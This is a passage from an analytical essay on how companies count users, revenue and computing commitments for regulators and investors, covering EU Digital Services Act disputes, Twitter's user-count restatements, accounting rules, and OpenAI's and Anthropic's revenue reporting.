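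The judges also limited what a platform may leave out of its count. As Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, a platform can't exclude people because they haven't registered, haven't bought anything, have refused cookies or came through an app. It may exclude accidental visits in which the person saw nothing it hosted. The court accepted that the minimum length of a counted visit could be anywhere from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. That range alone gives companies a lot of freedom, since many website visits end within 45 seconds.

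Zalando argued that the Act was too vague to be lawful because companies could count users in different ways, some too high and others too low. The judges replied that overcounting does no harm when all that matters is whether a service passes a threshold, but that undercounting would defeat the Act's purpose. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), another law firm's analysis, adds that the court blamed inconsistencies on companies that weren't complying properly rather than on the Act. The court left each provider responsible for choosing a reliable method that doesn't underestimate.

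This is a sensible way to treat a company that doesn't know how many recipients it has. If Zalando could have relied on its low estimate, other companies would have had a reason not to build systems that separate the two groups. But overcounting is harmless only from the regulator's side. A shop that really had 35 million recipients but could prove only that it had fewer than 80 million would take on duties meant for much larger services.

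Zalando told heise online for *EU court rejects Zalando's appeal* that the lack of a common method for counting users makes the law's application "incoherent" and "inconsistent". It has appealed to the higher Court of Justice. It still publishes two figures, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. The second is 36% of the first, close to the share of sales that the General Court refused to accept as a basis for the count, although Zalando may now calculate it differently. Amazon lost its challenge in November 2025, but according to EU Law Analysis (2026), it argued against the whole system of special rules for very large platforms.

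### Pornhub and the outside estimates

Pornhub initially reported 33 million EU recipients, according to TechYes (2023). Campaign groups complained in an open letter that some large pornography sites had escaped designation by publishing surprisingly small numbers. Access Now, a digital rights group, called Pornhub's figure "unlikely" because the analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the site received more than two billion visits a month.

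But visit counts are weak evidence of how many people use a site. If a third of those two billion visits came from the EU, 33 million people would have to make about 20 visits each in a month, which is high but possible. Similarweb's estimate of users was stronger evidence. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA* puts it at around 75 million in the EU. According to the same article, the Commission decided that Pornhub's own figure was unreliable, turned to outside data and designated the site in December 2023.

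Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said it had given the Commission extensive data and explanations of its method. Brussels Signal's *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement* (2024) gives Pornhub's updated user figure as 32 million for the six months to 31 January 2024. Aylo sued in March 2024. It argues that if Similarweb's data can decide the matter, that data should be audited as closely as Pornhub's own.

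This seems to me a fair point about evidence, though *Biometric Update* dismisses it as a technicality. Similarweb can't see Pornhub's server logs and has to estimate its audience from a sample. Almost three years later, the Commission still hasn't published its decision, so outsiders can't check why it chose the number it did. Still, this doesn't prove that Pornhub's figure of 32 million is right, because the company knows its own traffic best but also has the strongest reason to understate it.

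Judges heard Pornhub's case in November 2025. Aylo again argued that the Commission had relied on flawed data, according to *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status* (Brandstätter, 2025). The judges hadn't ruled by the time of Garot's 2026 analysis. The courts have refused Pornhub's request to delay publishing information about its advertisers, but that request did not concern how many people use the site.

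### Did the audience shrink, or did the method change?

In February 2025, four large pornography sites published lower EU user figures than six months before, three of them below 45 million. XVideos had reported 150 million users in 2023 and 84 million in August 2024, according to heise online's *User figures for porn platforms in the EU collapse*. It now reported 31 million. *Porn platforms report massively fewer users* (Bodoky, 2025) gives the other figures. XNXX, which reportedly has the same owner as XVideos, fell from 77 million to 46 million, while Pornhub and Stripchat each reported between 20 and 26 million.

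The operators said they had learned to count better. Many people visit these sites in a browser's incognito mode, which discards cookies at the end of each session, so the same person can be counted more than once. Brussels Signal's *WhatsApp faces tougher DSA rules while most porn sites do not* quotes XNXX as saying that it previously had to "guess a number ranging from roughly one to triple".

The explanation is plausible for part of the fall. XVideos told users that about 40% of them switched in and out of incognito mode. If the true audience was also 31 million in 2024, each person in that 40% would have had to count as a little over five visitors a month to produce the 84 million figure. That could easily happen on a site people visit every week. The drop from 84 million to 31 million is a factor of 2.7, which is within XNXX's "one to triple", but the drop from 150 million is a factor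 of 4.8, which is outside it. XVideos said its earlier figures came from experience and a rule of thumb, so the 150 million may never have been measured.

There are also reasons to be suspicious of the corrections. They came after the Commission had designated the sites, they all lowered the counts, and the owners stood to escape expensive duties, including age checks, which can drive visitors away. But a company determined to avoid designation probably wouldn't have reported 150 million users in the first place. XNXX's corrected count was also still a million above the threshold, and an owner picking a number to suit itself would presumably have chosen one below it.

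The episode shows how much leeway the companies had in choosing a figure. By XNXX's own account, a site with 20 million real users could have published 20 million or 60 million and defended either as its best guess. The episode doesn't show whether anyone used that leeway dishonestly. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the fall was real, because some people may have stopped visiting while the counting methods changed. To separate the two effects, XVideos would have had to publish results from both its old and new methods for the same six months, but it published only the new figure.

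The Commission didn't accept the new figures as a reason to end the designation of XVideos or Pornhub. A designation stays in force after a company reports a lower number, unless the Commission ends it after a separate review. The Commission opened investigations into all four sites in May 2025 and still lists XVideos, XNXX and Pornhub as very large. XVideos and XNXX had challenged their designations in court, but Garot reports that the court removed both cases from its register in February 2026, which normally means the company has withdrawn its case.

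### Stripchat is released

Stripchat, a live pornographic video service, is the only service whose designation the Commission has ended. After it was designated, it published user figures below 45 million, which several outside sources contradicted. In July 2024, Similarweb revised its estimates and put Stripchat clearly below the threshold. The Commission ended the designation on 27 May 2025 because the count had been below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*.

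That year must have begun by late May 2024, before Similarweb published its revision, so the Commission seems to have accepted new figures for some earlier months as well. This helps Stripchat's owner, Technius, which is still trying to have the original 2023 decision annulled. Technius argues that new data show the site should never have been on the list (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). If it wins, it could recover the fees it paid. But the revision doesn't directly show how many people used Stripchat in 2023.

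The case also supports Aylo's complaint about outside data. The Commission relied on independent estimates to catch companies that undercount, and in Stripchat's case one of those estimates changed enough to reverse the outcome. Outside estimates are useful as a warning that a company's figure may be wrong, but they seem much less suitable for deciding the status of a service whose true user count could be 40 million or 50 million.

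### Meta and TikTok win, but keep paying

The Commission charges very large services an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them, and each service's fee must be proportionate to its number of active recipients. When it set the 2023 fees, the Commission decided it couldn't use the companies' own figures because they had used different methods and data, and some wanted their calculations kept confidential. It made its own estimates with data from Similarweb and Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, and attached the method to each fee decision.

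Meta and TikTok sued, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions setting their fees. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025) summarises both judgments. The Commission was allowed to use a common method and outside data. But the user count is an essential part of the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act, which governments and the Parliament could have objected to. The Commission bypassed them by putting the method in an annex to each company's bill.

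In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the Commission argued before the General Court of the European Union that detailed rules for counting users would need rewriting every year as estimation tools changed. The judges weren't persuaded, partly because the Digital Services Act mentions changing technology as a reason to write such rules. They also held that "active recipient" must mean the same thing throughout the Act. TikTok had complained that the Commission in effect used one method to designate services and another to bill them.

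One remark in the judgment shows why a method accurate enough for dividing up a fee may be useless for deciding which services are above the designation threshold. Each service's share of the fee depends on its size relative to the others, so a method that doubles every count leaves the shares unchanged. The same error would put a service with 30 million recipients above the threshold, because it would appear to have 60 million.

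Meta and TikTok didn't get their money back. The judges kept the fees in force until the Commission replaces them, which it must do within 12 months of the judgments becoming final. The Commission has appealed, so that period hasn't started. Garot cites the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who finds it ironic that the court has in effect required the Commission to write a counting method. The Commission's first draft of the Act would have required this, but legislators made it optional.

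The European Commission's *Report on the overall annual costs incurred* (2026) lists eleven cases about the fees that were pending at the end of March. Two are the appeals over the 2023 fees, three concern 2024 and six concern 2025. Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat have also sued, as Meta and TikTok did earlier. Stripchat's case, filed in February 2026, is about a fee set six months after its designation had ended. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) says that the companies object to how the Commission measures users and to its use of profits across a whole corporate group.

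The services were charged a modest €54.8 million in total in 2025. The appeals matter more for the counting method they may produce than for the money. Brandstätter (2026) wrote in August, in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, that the missing method could determine whether smaller services, and services that mix their own content with other people's, cross 45 million users.

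The Commission has been slower to admit a problem with the threshold itself. That November, its *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) called the threshold of 45 million users "well calibrated". The report notes that the threshold would have to change if the EU's population moved by 5% from its 2020 level, and that the population had grown by only 2.7 million. Yet the Commission had written in its fee decisions that it couldn't reliably compare the companies' declared figures in the time available. A 5% change in population would move the threshold by about 2 million, while the choice of counting method moved Zalando's count by more than 50 million.

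### Figures that say only "below 45 million"

Some services avoid most of these arguments by not publishing an exact count. Pexels, a photo library, says that its monthly users in the EU were below 45 million between January and June 2026. Hoppy's *Digital Services Act* (2024) page says "well below 45 million". Both statements would be true of a service with 5,000 users, and Pexels's would also be true of one with 44.9 million.

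The guidance helped to create this practice. When companies asked whether they had to publish the actual number, officials answered that they had to publish "information on the average monthly active recipients", which isn't a clear yes. The Commission can still ask for the exact number, and a small website has little reason to spend money on a precise count. But when a service is growing towards the threshold, publishing only "below 45 million" hides the growth that a regulator would want to see. Precise figures are possible even for small products. Adobe's *Information Pursuant to the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives separate figures for nine products, the lowest being 2,766 users for one of its marketplaces.

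The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and very large online search engines), updated on 6 November 2026, mixes exact user counts, old counts and phrases.

| Service | Figure in the list (millions) | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | "above 45" | No exact number |
| Pornhub | "above 45" | The Commission's finding; Aylo reported 32 million in early 2024 |
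| XVideos | 160 | The company reported 31 million in February 2025 |
| Temu | 75 | The company had reported about 93.7 million by October 2024 |
| LinkedIn | 45.2 and 132.5 | Logged-in users and logged-out visits, listed separately |
| Roblox | 46.6 | About 4% above the threshold |
| ChatGPT | 159.1 | OpenAI's latest figure is 185.6 million |

According to a note under the list, most figures are the companies' own, and the Commission hasn't necessarily endorsed their methods. LinkedIn's result depends heavily on whether logged-out visitors are counted. Its logged-in count is just over the 45 million threshold, so a small correction could take it below, while any reasonable allowance for logged-out visitors would put it well above.

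The EU's Digital Services Act required WhatsApp to report a narrow user count. Private messaging doesn't make a service an online platform under the Act, so WhatsApp counted only the people who used its public channels. It reported about 46.8 million for the second half of 2024, and the Commission designated it a very large online platform in January 2026, nearly a year after the figure appeared. Anyone who took that figure for WhatsApp's total audience would badly underestimate its reach.

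### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says that each service had declared at least 45 million users. The three services have until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. OpenAI declared 159.1 million users, and unlike Pornhub's figure, this one was not disputed.

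OpenAI's figure was far enough above the 45 million threshold that its weaknesses didn't matter. Even if OpenAI had counted every person three times, the worst error XNXX described, ChatGPT would still have had 53 million recipients. A year earlier, the counting method could have mattered. OpenAI reported 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, and a rule that counted 9% more people would have put ChatGPT over the threshold. Its next figure was 120.4 million, so counting more people would have made ChatGPT cross the threshold at most one reporting period earlier.

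The longer delay came from deciding whether ChatGPT met a different definition, that of a search engine. OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure in October 2025, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that month that officials were assessing the question. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that the term covers a service that writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. The Commission took about ten months to reach the same conclusion. By contrast, it had designated the Chinese shopping site Shein two months after Shein reported 108 million users.

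The classification also explains why OpenAI's figure covers only ChatGPT's search features. The Commission, however, lists the designated service as "ChatGPT". It hadn't published the decision by early November, so it isn't clear how far the new duties apply to the rest of the product. OpenAI still has a financial reason to count conservatively, because its share of the supervisory fee will depend on the number of recipients.

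### The Digital Markets Act's counting rules

A second EU law, the Digital Markets Act, shows that legislators could have written more precise counting rules. It places competition duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and at least 10,000 business users there a year. An annex to the Act explains how to count both.

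The annex defines an active user separately for each kind of service. A person is an active user of a search engine if they engage with it at least once in the month, for instance by making a query. Users of a messaging service must start or take part in a communication, while users of a virtual assistant need only activate it or ask it a question. If the Commission applied the virtual assistant definition to ChatGPT, people who chat without using search would count, and the total would be higher than OpenAI's figure for search.

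Under the annex to the Digital Markets Act, companies count each signed-in user once and submit a separate, anonymised count of people who use the service without signing in. That second count can rely on cookies or internet addresses if the service can't work without them. The monthly average covers most of the financial year, so a company can leave out an unusual month. These rules would have settled some of the Digital Services Act disputes, including whether to average months or add them up. They wouldn't have solved the incognito problem, because counting cookies produces the same duplicates under either law. Zalando cited the annex to argue that the Digital Services Act was too vague, but the General Court held that one law's greater detail didn't make the other unlawful.

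More detailed rules haven't ended litigation. In June 2026 the General Court ruled on Meta's challenge to two gatekeeper designations. *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the judges accepted the Commission's counting method for Messenger, which had its own app and worked without an active Facebook account. They annulled the designation of Marketplace, Facebook's classified-ads service, partly because Meta had changed it in 2023 and the Commission's way of identifying business users no longer fitted it. The annex had told the Commission how to count business users, but someone still had to decide which Marketplace sellers were businesses.

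## How does accounting control figures that depend on judgement?

Even detailed counting rules, like those in the Digital Markets Act's annex, require someone to decide how they apply to a particular business. Accountants have dealt with that problem for much longer. A company that buys $12 million of chips has to spread the cost over the years it expects to use them, recording $3 million a year if it expects four years and $2 million if it expects six. Nobody can know in advance which estimate is right, so accounting standards leave it to the company's managers but require them to publish their choice and apply it consistently. Managers often have to republish old figures when they change a method, and they have to show how any figure they devise themselves relates to a standard one.

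These conditions have gaps. If the managers start depreciating the chips over six years instead of four, annual profit goes up. Accounting rules treat this as a new estimate rather than a new method, so the company changes only its future figures. Its profits can then appear to improve when nothing about the business has changed.

### Definitions and consistent use

Twitter's *Form 8-K* (2017), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives a typical published definition of a daily active user as someone who logged in and opened Twitter through its website or mobile apps on a given day. The quarterly figure was the average of the daily counts. Twitter disclosed in a footnote that before the third quarter of 2016 it had also counted people who came through its desktop apps and other companies' services. Anyone comparing 2015 with 2017 can therefore see that the 2015 figure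 used a broader definition.

Twitter defined its daily users carefully but published only their percentage growth, such as 14% for one quarter. The SEC had already asked about this. According to Fortune (2017), the company replied that growth was the more important indicator, and that a total would cause confusion because rivals such as Facebook defined daily users differently. The reply was partly right, because a rule that counts 10% too many people every year leaves the growth rate unchanged. But growth of 14% could describe a service with 10 million daily users or 150 million, and investors could not tell which.

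A company can also define a measure consistently for years and then stop using it. In 2017, Twitter's main figure was 330 million monthly users. By 2022 it was 229 million "monetizable" daily users, which counts only accounts that log in through paid products or apps able to show adverts. Twitter defined both measures clearly, but nobody outside the company could combine them into one series.

### Twitter's two corrections

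Restatement means republishing earlier figures after an error or a change of definition. Twitter restated its user counts twice, and both cases resemble problems AI companies have now.

In October 2017, Twitter announced that since the end of 2014 its monthly user total had included some people who weren't using Twitter. They had received text messages sent through Twitter's systems by other companies' apps, which used a Twitter tool called Digits to confirm customers' identities.

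| Quarter | Monthly users as first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2016 | 319 million | 318 million |
| Q1 2017 | 328 million | 327 million |
| Q2 2017 | 328 million | 326 million |

The error was under 1%, but Twitter corrected only three of the eleven affected quarters because it had deleted the older data. It estimated that the earlier errors were smaller. The partial correction also distorted growth rates. Reported growth over the year to the second quarter of 2017 fell from 4.8% to 4.1%, partly because Twitter was now comparing a corrected figure with an uncorrected one. Twitter acknowledged this and said that correcting every quarter would have made its growth look higher.

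Twitter's decision about Digits is the closest precedent for API traffic. Twitter concluded that people don't become its users just because another company's app sends them something through Twitter's systems. By that reasoning, OpenAI shouldn't count a travel firm's customers as ChatGPT users when the firm's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. The precedent is weaker for a count of the people a model reaches, because people who received a Digits message got a login code and no Twitter content, whereas the travel firm's customers read answers that the model wrote.

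Twitter (2022) corrected a second error in April of that year. In March 2019 it had started letting people link several accounts to switch between them easily. From then on, whenever someone took an action in their main account, Twitter counted all the linked accounts as active that day. It could recalculate only five of the twelve affected quarters, for the same reason as before. In those five, the error overstated daily users by between 1.4 and 1.9 million, again less than 1%.

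The correction didn't change Twitter's definition of a user. Someone who uses two accounts on the same day still counts as two users, because Twitter allows people to have more than one account. The company also estimated, from a sample of accounts, that fewer than 5% of its daily users were fake or spam accounts, and warned that the true share could be higher. Five per cent of 229 million is about 11 million accounts, six times the largest correction. Restating the figures let Twitter correct a counting mistake to the nearest hundred thousand, but didn't reduce the much larger uncertainty in its judgement of which accounts were real.

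### Reconciling a company's own measure with a standard one

Companies often report measures that leave out costs they consider unusual or unimportant. Regulation G, a US rule from 2003, lets public companies do this if they also show the nearest measure under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) and itemize the differences between the two (a reconciliation).

Twitter favoured "adjusted EBITDA", a version of profit that leaves out interest, tax, the falling value of its equipment and several other costs. For the third quarter of 2017, its adjusted EBITDA was $207 million, but under US accounting rules (GAAP) it lost $21 million. The accounts in Twitter's filing show where the difference came from.

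| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net loss under GAAP | −21 |
| Income tax | +4 |
| Interest and other expenses | +25 |
| Depreciation and amortisation (the falling value of equipment and other assets) | +97 |
| Pay in the form of shares | +101 |
| Restructuring and one-off items (the remainder) | +1 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 207 |

Nearly half of Twitter's adjusted profit comes from leaving out the shares it paid its staff. A reconciliation is valuable because it lets readers who consider that pay a real cost subtract it. It doesn't settle whose definition of profit is better, but people who disagree can work from the same numbers.

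Regulation G is weaker on forecasts. In the same filing, Twitter forecast adjusted EBITDA of $220–240 million for the next quarter without a reconciliation, which it said was "not available without unreasonable effort". The rule allows this, so a company can set expectations with its own measure months before it has to reconcile that measure with the standard accounting figure.

Regulation G covers only financial measures, which is the more important limit for AI. The SEC has said that numbers of subscribers, employees and advertisers fall outside the rule. A company that leaves share-based pay out of its profit has to show the amount, but it has no equivalent duty when it adds logged-out visitors to its user count.

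IFRS 18, a new international standard on how companies present their accounts, takes effect on 1 January 2027. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, expects it to bring more discipline to "management-defined performance measures", such as adjusted profits. According to *From IAS 1 to IFRS 18*, a guide by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, companies must use a single note to their accounts to define each measure, explain how they calculate it and why they report it, and reconcile it with a standard total. Auditors have to check this note because it is part of the financial statements, whereas a Regulation G reconciliation in a press release needs no audit.

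If a company changes one of these measures, it has to give its reasons and rework the previous year's figure, unless reworking it is "impracticable". IFRS Community's *Presentation and Disclosure of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)* explains that a company relying on this exception has to say so. Twitter's explanation for its missing quarters would probably have qualified for the exception, although the data was missing only because Twitter hadn't kept it.

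The accounting standard IFRS 18 won't cover the figures that matter most here. BDO's *IFRS 18 requires detailed disclosure about management-defined performance measures* defines such a measure as a subtotal of income and expenses that a company uses in public. An adjusted profit fits that definition, but a count of users or chips doesn't, and neither does revenue alone, since it includes no expenses. IFRS 18 also doesn't apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which report under US rules. Hong Kong has adopted an equivalent standard, so Z.ai and MiniMax, which listed there, will probably have to follow it for their adjusted profits.

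### The SEC's guidance on user counts

In 2020 the SEC tried to fill part of the gap that Regulation G leaves by issuing guidance on "key performance indicators", such as daily and monthly active users, total customers, and energy use (Federal Register, 2020). When a company discusses such a figure in the section of its official reports where managers explain the results, the SEC generally expects it to define the figure and explain how it is calculated, why it matters to investors, and how managers use it. The company should also consider whether to disclose the estimates and assumptions behind the figure.

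If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how much the change affected the old and new figures. If the change is big enough, it should consider recalculating the old figures. For OpenAI's switch from counting logged-in users to counting everyone, this would mean publishing both counts for at least one common date.

A footnote adds that the figures a company publishes shouldn't differ materially from the ones its managers use to run the business. This test could catch some flattering choices. If a company's executives watch daily users but it publishes only monthly users, it would need to explain why.

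The SEC's guidance is less demanding than it first appears. The SEC repeatedly says what companies "should consider", and limits several of its requests to material information, meaning information important enough to matter to investors. The guidance also builds on duties that companies already had, and Twitter followed most of the advice in its 2017 correction, before the SEC issued it. Twitter's 2022 correction looks much the same. This suggests that the SEC was recording good practice more than changing it, although two corrections by one company are weak evidence.

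The guidance covers a part of the report that auditors don't audit, and companies whose shares aren't publicly traded generally don't publish the report. OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 but has since pushed the listing back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Until it files publicly, it can announce 1.2 billion weekly users without following the guidance.

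### Gross or net: OpenAI and Anthropic

Even with standard rules, audits and decades of case law on revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic uses gross reporting, which lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI uses net reporting, which leaves that cut out of revenue.

Companies can't simply choose whether to report gross or net revenue. They have to judge whether they are the principal in the sale or only an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says this depends on who controls the relationship with the client and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells its models. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according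 to The Decoder. Both could be right, because their contracts differ, but outsiders can't read the contracts to check.

The choice between gross and net reporting doesn't change the profit. If a customer pays $100, the provider keeps $30 and the service costs $40 to run, the AI company makes $30 either way. That is 30% of its $100 revenue under gross reporting and 43% of its $70 revenue under net reporting, so a company that reports gross looks bigger but less profitable per dollar of sales.

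Anthropic's stock market filing lets us estimate how much this matters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers, up from 11% in 2023, and that its fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion. Subtracting that increase from the half-year's revenue of $16.3 billion leaves about $13.6 billion, or 17% less.

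The adjustment is larger for OpenAI because its share of each Azure sale is so small. OpenAI's investors put its annualised revenue in September 2026 at $70 billion by trying to match Anthropic's method, while OpenAI's own method gave nearly $50 billion, according to the Financial Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*.

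Taking Anthropic's annualised revenue as roughly $65 billion that autumn, the method decides which company is ahead.

| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | $50 billion | $65 billion |
| Gross for both | $70 billion | $65 billion |
| Net for both | $50 billion | $54 billion |

The last row assumes that partners still took the same share of Anthropic's revenue as in the first half of the year. Anthropic leads by 30% if each company uses its own method, and by less than 10% if both report net. OpenAI leads if both report gross. Epoch AI describes Anthropic's method as inflating its revenue relative to OpenAI's, but it would be equally fair to say that OpenAI's method deflates OpenAI's revenue relative to Anthropic's.

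OpenAI's $70 billion is the least reliable number in the table. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* explains it differently, reporting that investors took an estimate of $40 billion for August and added growth of 70%. That makes $68 billion, exactly the figure CNBC had reported. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that its figure counted gross revenue from partnerships. Both explanations might be partly true, but if the investors' arithmetic is the whole explanation, the $70 billion isn't a gross figure and OpenAI's lead in the middle row disappears.

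A reconciliation of a few lines would have settled this, but none was published. "Annualised revenue" has no standard definition either. Companies often multiply one month's sales by twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks' revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, according to The Decoder. All these methods assume that revenue will continue at its recent rate for a year.

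### Carbon reporting requires both answers

Carbon reporting is the closest parallel to AI companies' figures outside finance. Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard that divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, for example from diesel generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products. An AI company that trains a model in its own data centre reports the emissions from the electricity under scope 2. If it rents the same chips from a cloud provider, those emissions fall under scope 3, which the Protocol's main corporate standard makes optional to report.

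The scopes don't remove the boundary problem, but every reader knows where the boundaries are. When a company's scope 2 figure falls because it moved work from its own data centre to a rented one, readers can more easily recognise the fall as a change of category.

The Protocol also requires companies to recalculate emissions for their base year, the year they measure progress from, after a significant change in structure or method. Suppose a company with a base year of 2020 emitted 100,000 tonnes that year and has since bought a rival that emitted 30,000 tonnes in the same year. If the combined company now emits 125,000 tonnes, its emissions look 25% higher than the original base, but they are about 4% lower than the recalculated base of 130,000 tonnes. The rule is weakened because each company decides how large a change must be to count as significant.

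The Protocol's treatment of electricity is the most useful technique for AI figures. Since 2015, companies in markets where they can buy certificates or contracts for clean power have had to report scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted for, so buying enough renewable energy certificates can bring the figure close to zero.

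In September 2024 the Guardian compared large technology companies' official emissions figures with location-based ones. It estimated that from 2020 to 2022 the emissions of data centres owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were about 7.6 times the official figures. Meta's official scope 2 figure for 2022 was 273 tonnes, while its data centres alone emitted more than 3.8 million tonnes under the location-based method. The second figure is about 14,000 times the first, a far larger gap than any between counting rules for compute or users.

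The Guardian could make this comparison largely because the companies had published both figures, and it doesn't prove that they lied. Each method leaves something out. The market-based figure gives a company credit for certificates even if the clean power came from a distant wind farm while its data centre was running on gas. The location-based figure gives no credit to a company that pays for a new wind farm next door. Requiring companies to report both figures lets readers see how far contracts lower a company's figure, which a single compromise method would hide.

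The rule doesn't control which number goes in the headline. Companies built their climate claims on the market-based figure and left the location-based one in the tables. The Protocol has since proposed that companies using the market-based method must match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour and within the same region.

### How Anthropic's prospectus counts customers and computing

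Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1* (2026), is a test of what these rules get an AI developer to disclose. The company submitted it to the SEC on 26 October and amended it a week later.

The prospectus counts business customers by how much they spend. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, and 250 at least $10 million. Spending is a much firmer measure than active users because auditors can trace it to invoices and customers are unlikely to spend $100,000 by accident.

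The count of large customers can still mislead about growth. Anthropic also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that the same group of customers spent $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier. At that rate, a customer that spent $12,000 in the first year would have spent more than $100,000 in the second, so much of the twelvefold rise in large customers could come from existing customers spending more. Averages like this also depend heavily on the biggest spenders. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

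Anthropic's accounts include a lot of information about computing costs, but the way they classify those costs affects how profitable the company looks. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out that the company records model development as research, not as a cost of revenue. This is normal for software, which a firm can sell for years after writing it. But models that Anthropic had released within the previous six months produced over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter. OnlyCFO calculates that if half of Anthropic's research spending counted as a cost of revenue, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) would have been about 55.5% in the first half of the year. OnlyCFO says the choice of half is arbitrary, but it is a reasonable way to test how much the classification matters.

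Anthropic's prospectus presents future computing capacity mainly as money the company has agreed to spend, and outlets that read it reported very different totals. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cloud agreements at around $450 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) added up the contracts with named suppliers and got $637 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. The amended filing gave $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) later reported $900.9 billion, plus $150–175 billion in commitments without fixed dollar amounts.

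Some of the difference may reflect new contracts, but most of it probably comes from what each total includes. Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, whereas its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. The cost of other agreements depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver. An investor worried about debt should look mostly at the contracts Anthropic can't cancel, while someone tracking concentrated power would want to know how much computing it could obtain if every deal went ahead. Neither can work out from a dollar total how many FLOP the money will buy, because that depends on which chips arrive and their hourly price.

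## When is a narrow definition or an omission serious enough to count as misleading?

An error or omission is material if it is important enough to affect the people relying on a report. Accounting standards apply only to material items, so a company can leave a mistake uncorrected if it decides the mistake is too small to matter. US courts use the same idea to decide when a misleading statement to investors breaks the law. The tests come from disputes about shares and profits, but an AI company's compute and user figures raise the same question, because a 3% error in one of them can be trivial or decisive.

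### The Supreme Court's test

The U.S. Supreme Court set the main test in 1976, in TSC Industries v. Northway. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to swap their shares for National's preferred shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares at a set price). Their statement to shareholders mentioned an investment bank's opinion that the offer was fair, partly because it carried a "substantial premium" over the market price. It left out that the bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, although they were trading at $5.25.

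Holders of TSC's common shares would receive 22% more than the market price if each warrant was worth $5.25, but only 2% more if it was worth $3.50. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen because of the offer. The premium over the price in early October, when they set the terms, was 14% even with warrants valued at $3.50. All three percentages were calculated correctly for the same offer.

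The lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, though it doesn't have to be one that would have changed the vote. Justice Marshall warned that a lower bar could frighten managers into burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court overturned the ruling that TSC's omissions were material as a matter of law, because reasonable people could disagree about whether they were material.

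The total mix idea is useful for AI figures because readers know such different amounts. Learning that DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 leaves out V3-Base would tell an engineer who has read the whole paper little, but it would greatly change how someone who has seen only the $294,000 understands the figure. A court applying the test would have to decide how much of the paper a reasonable reader reads, and that decision could settle the case.

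### Why a small error can matter

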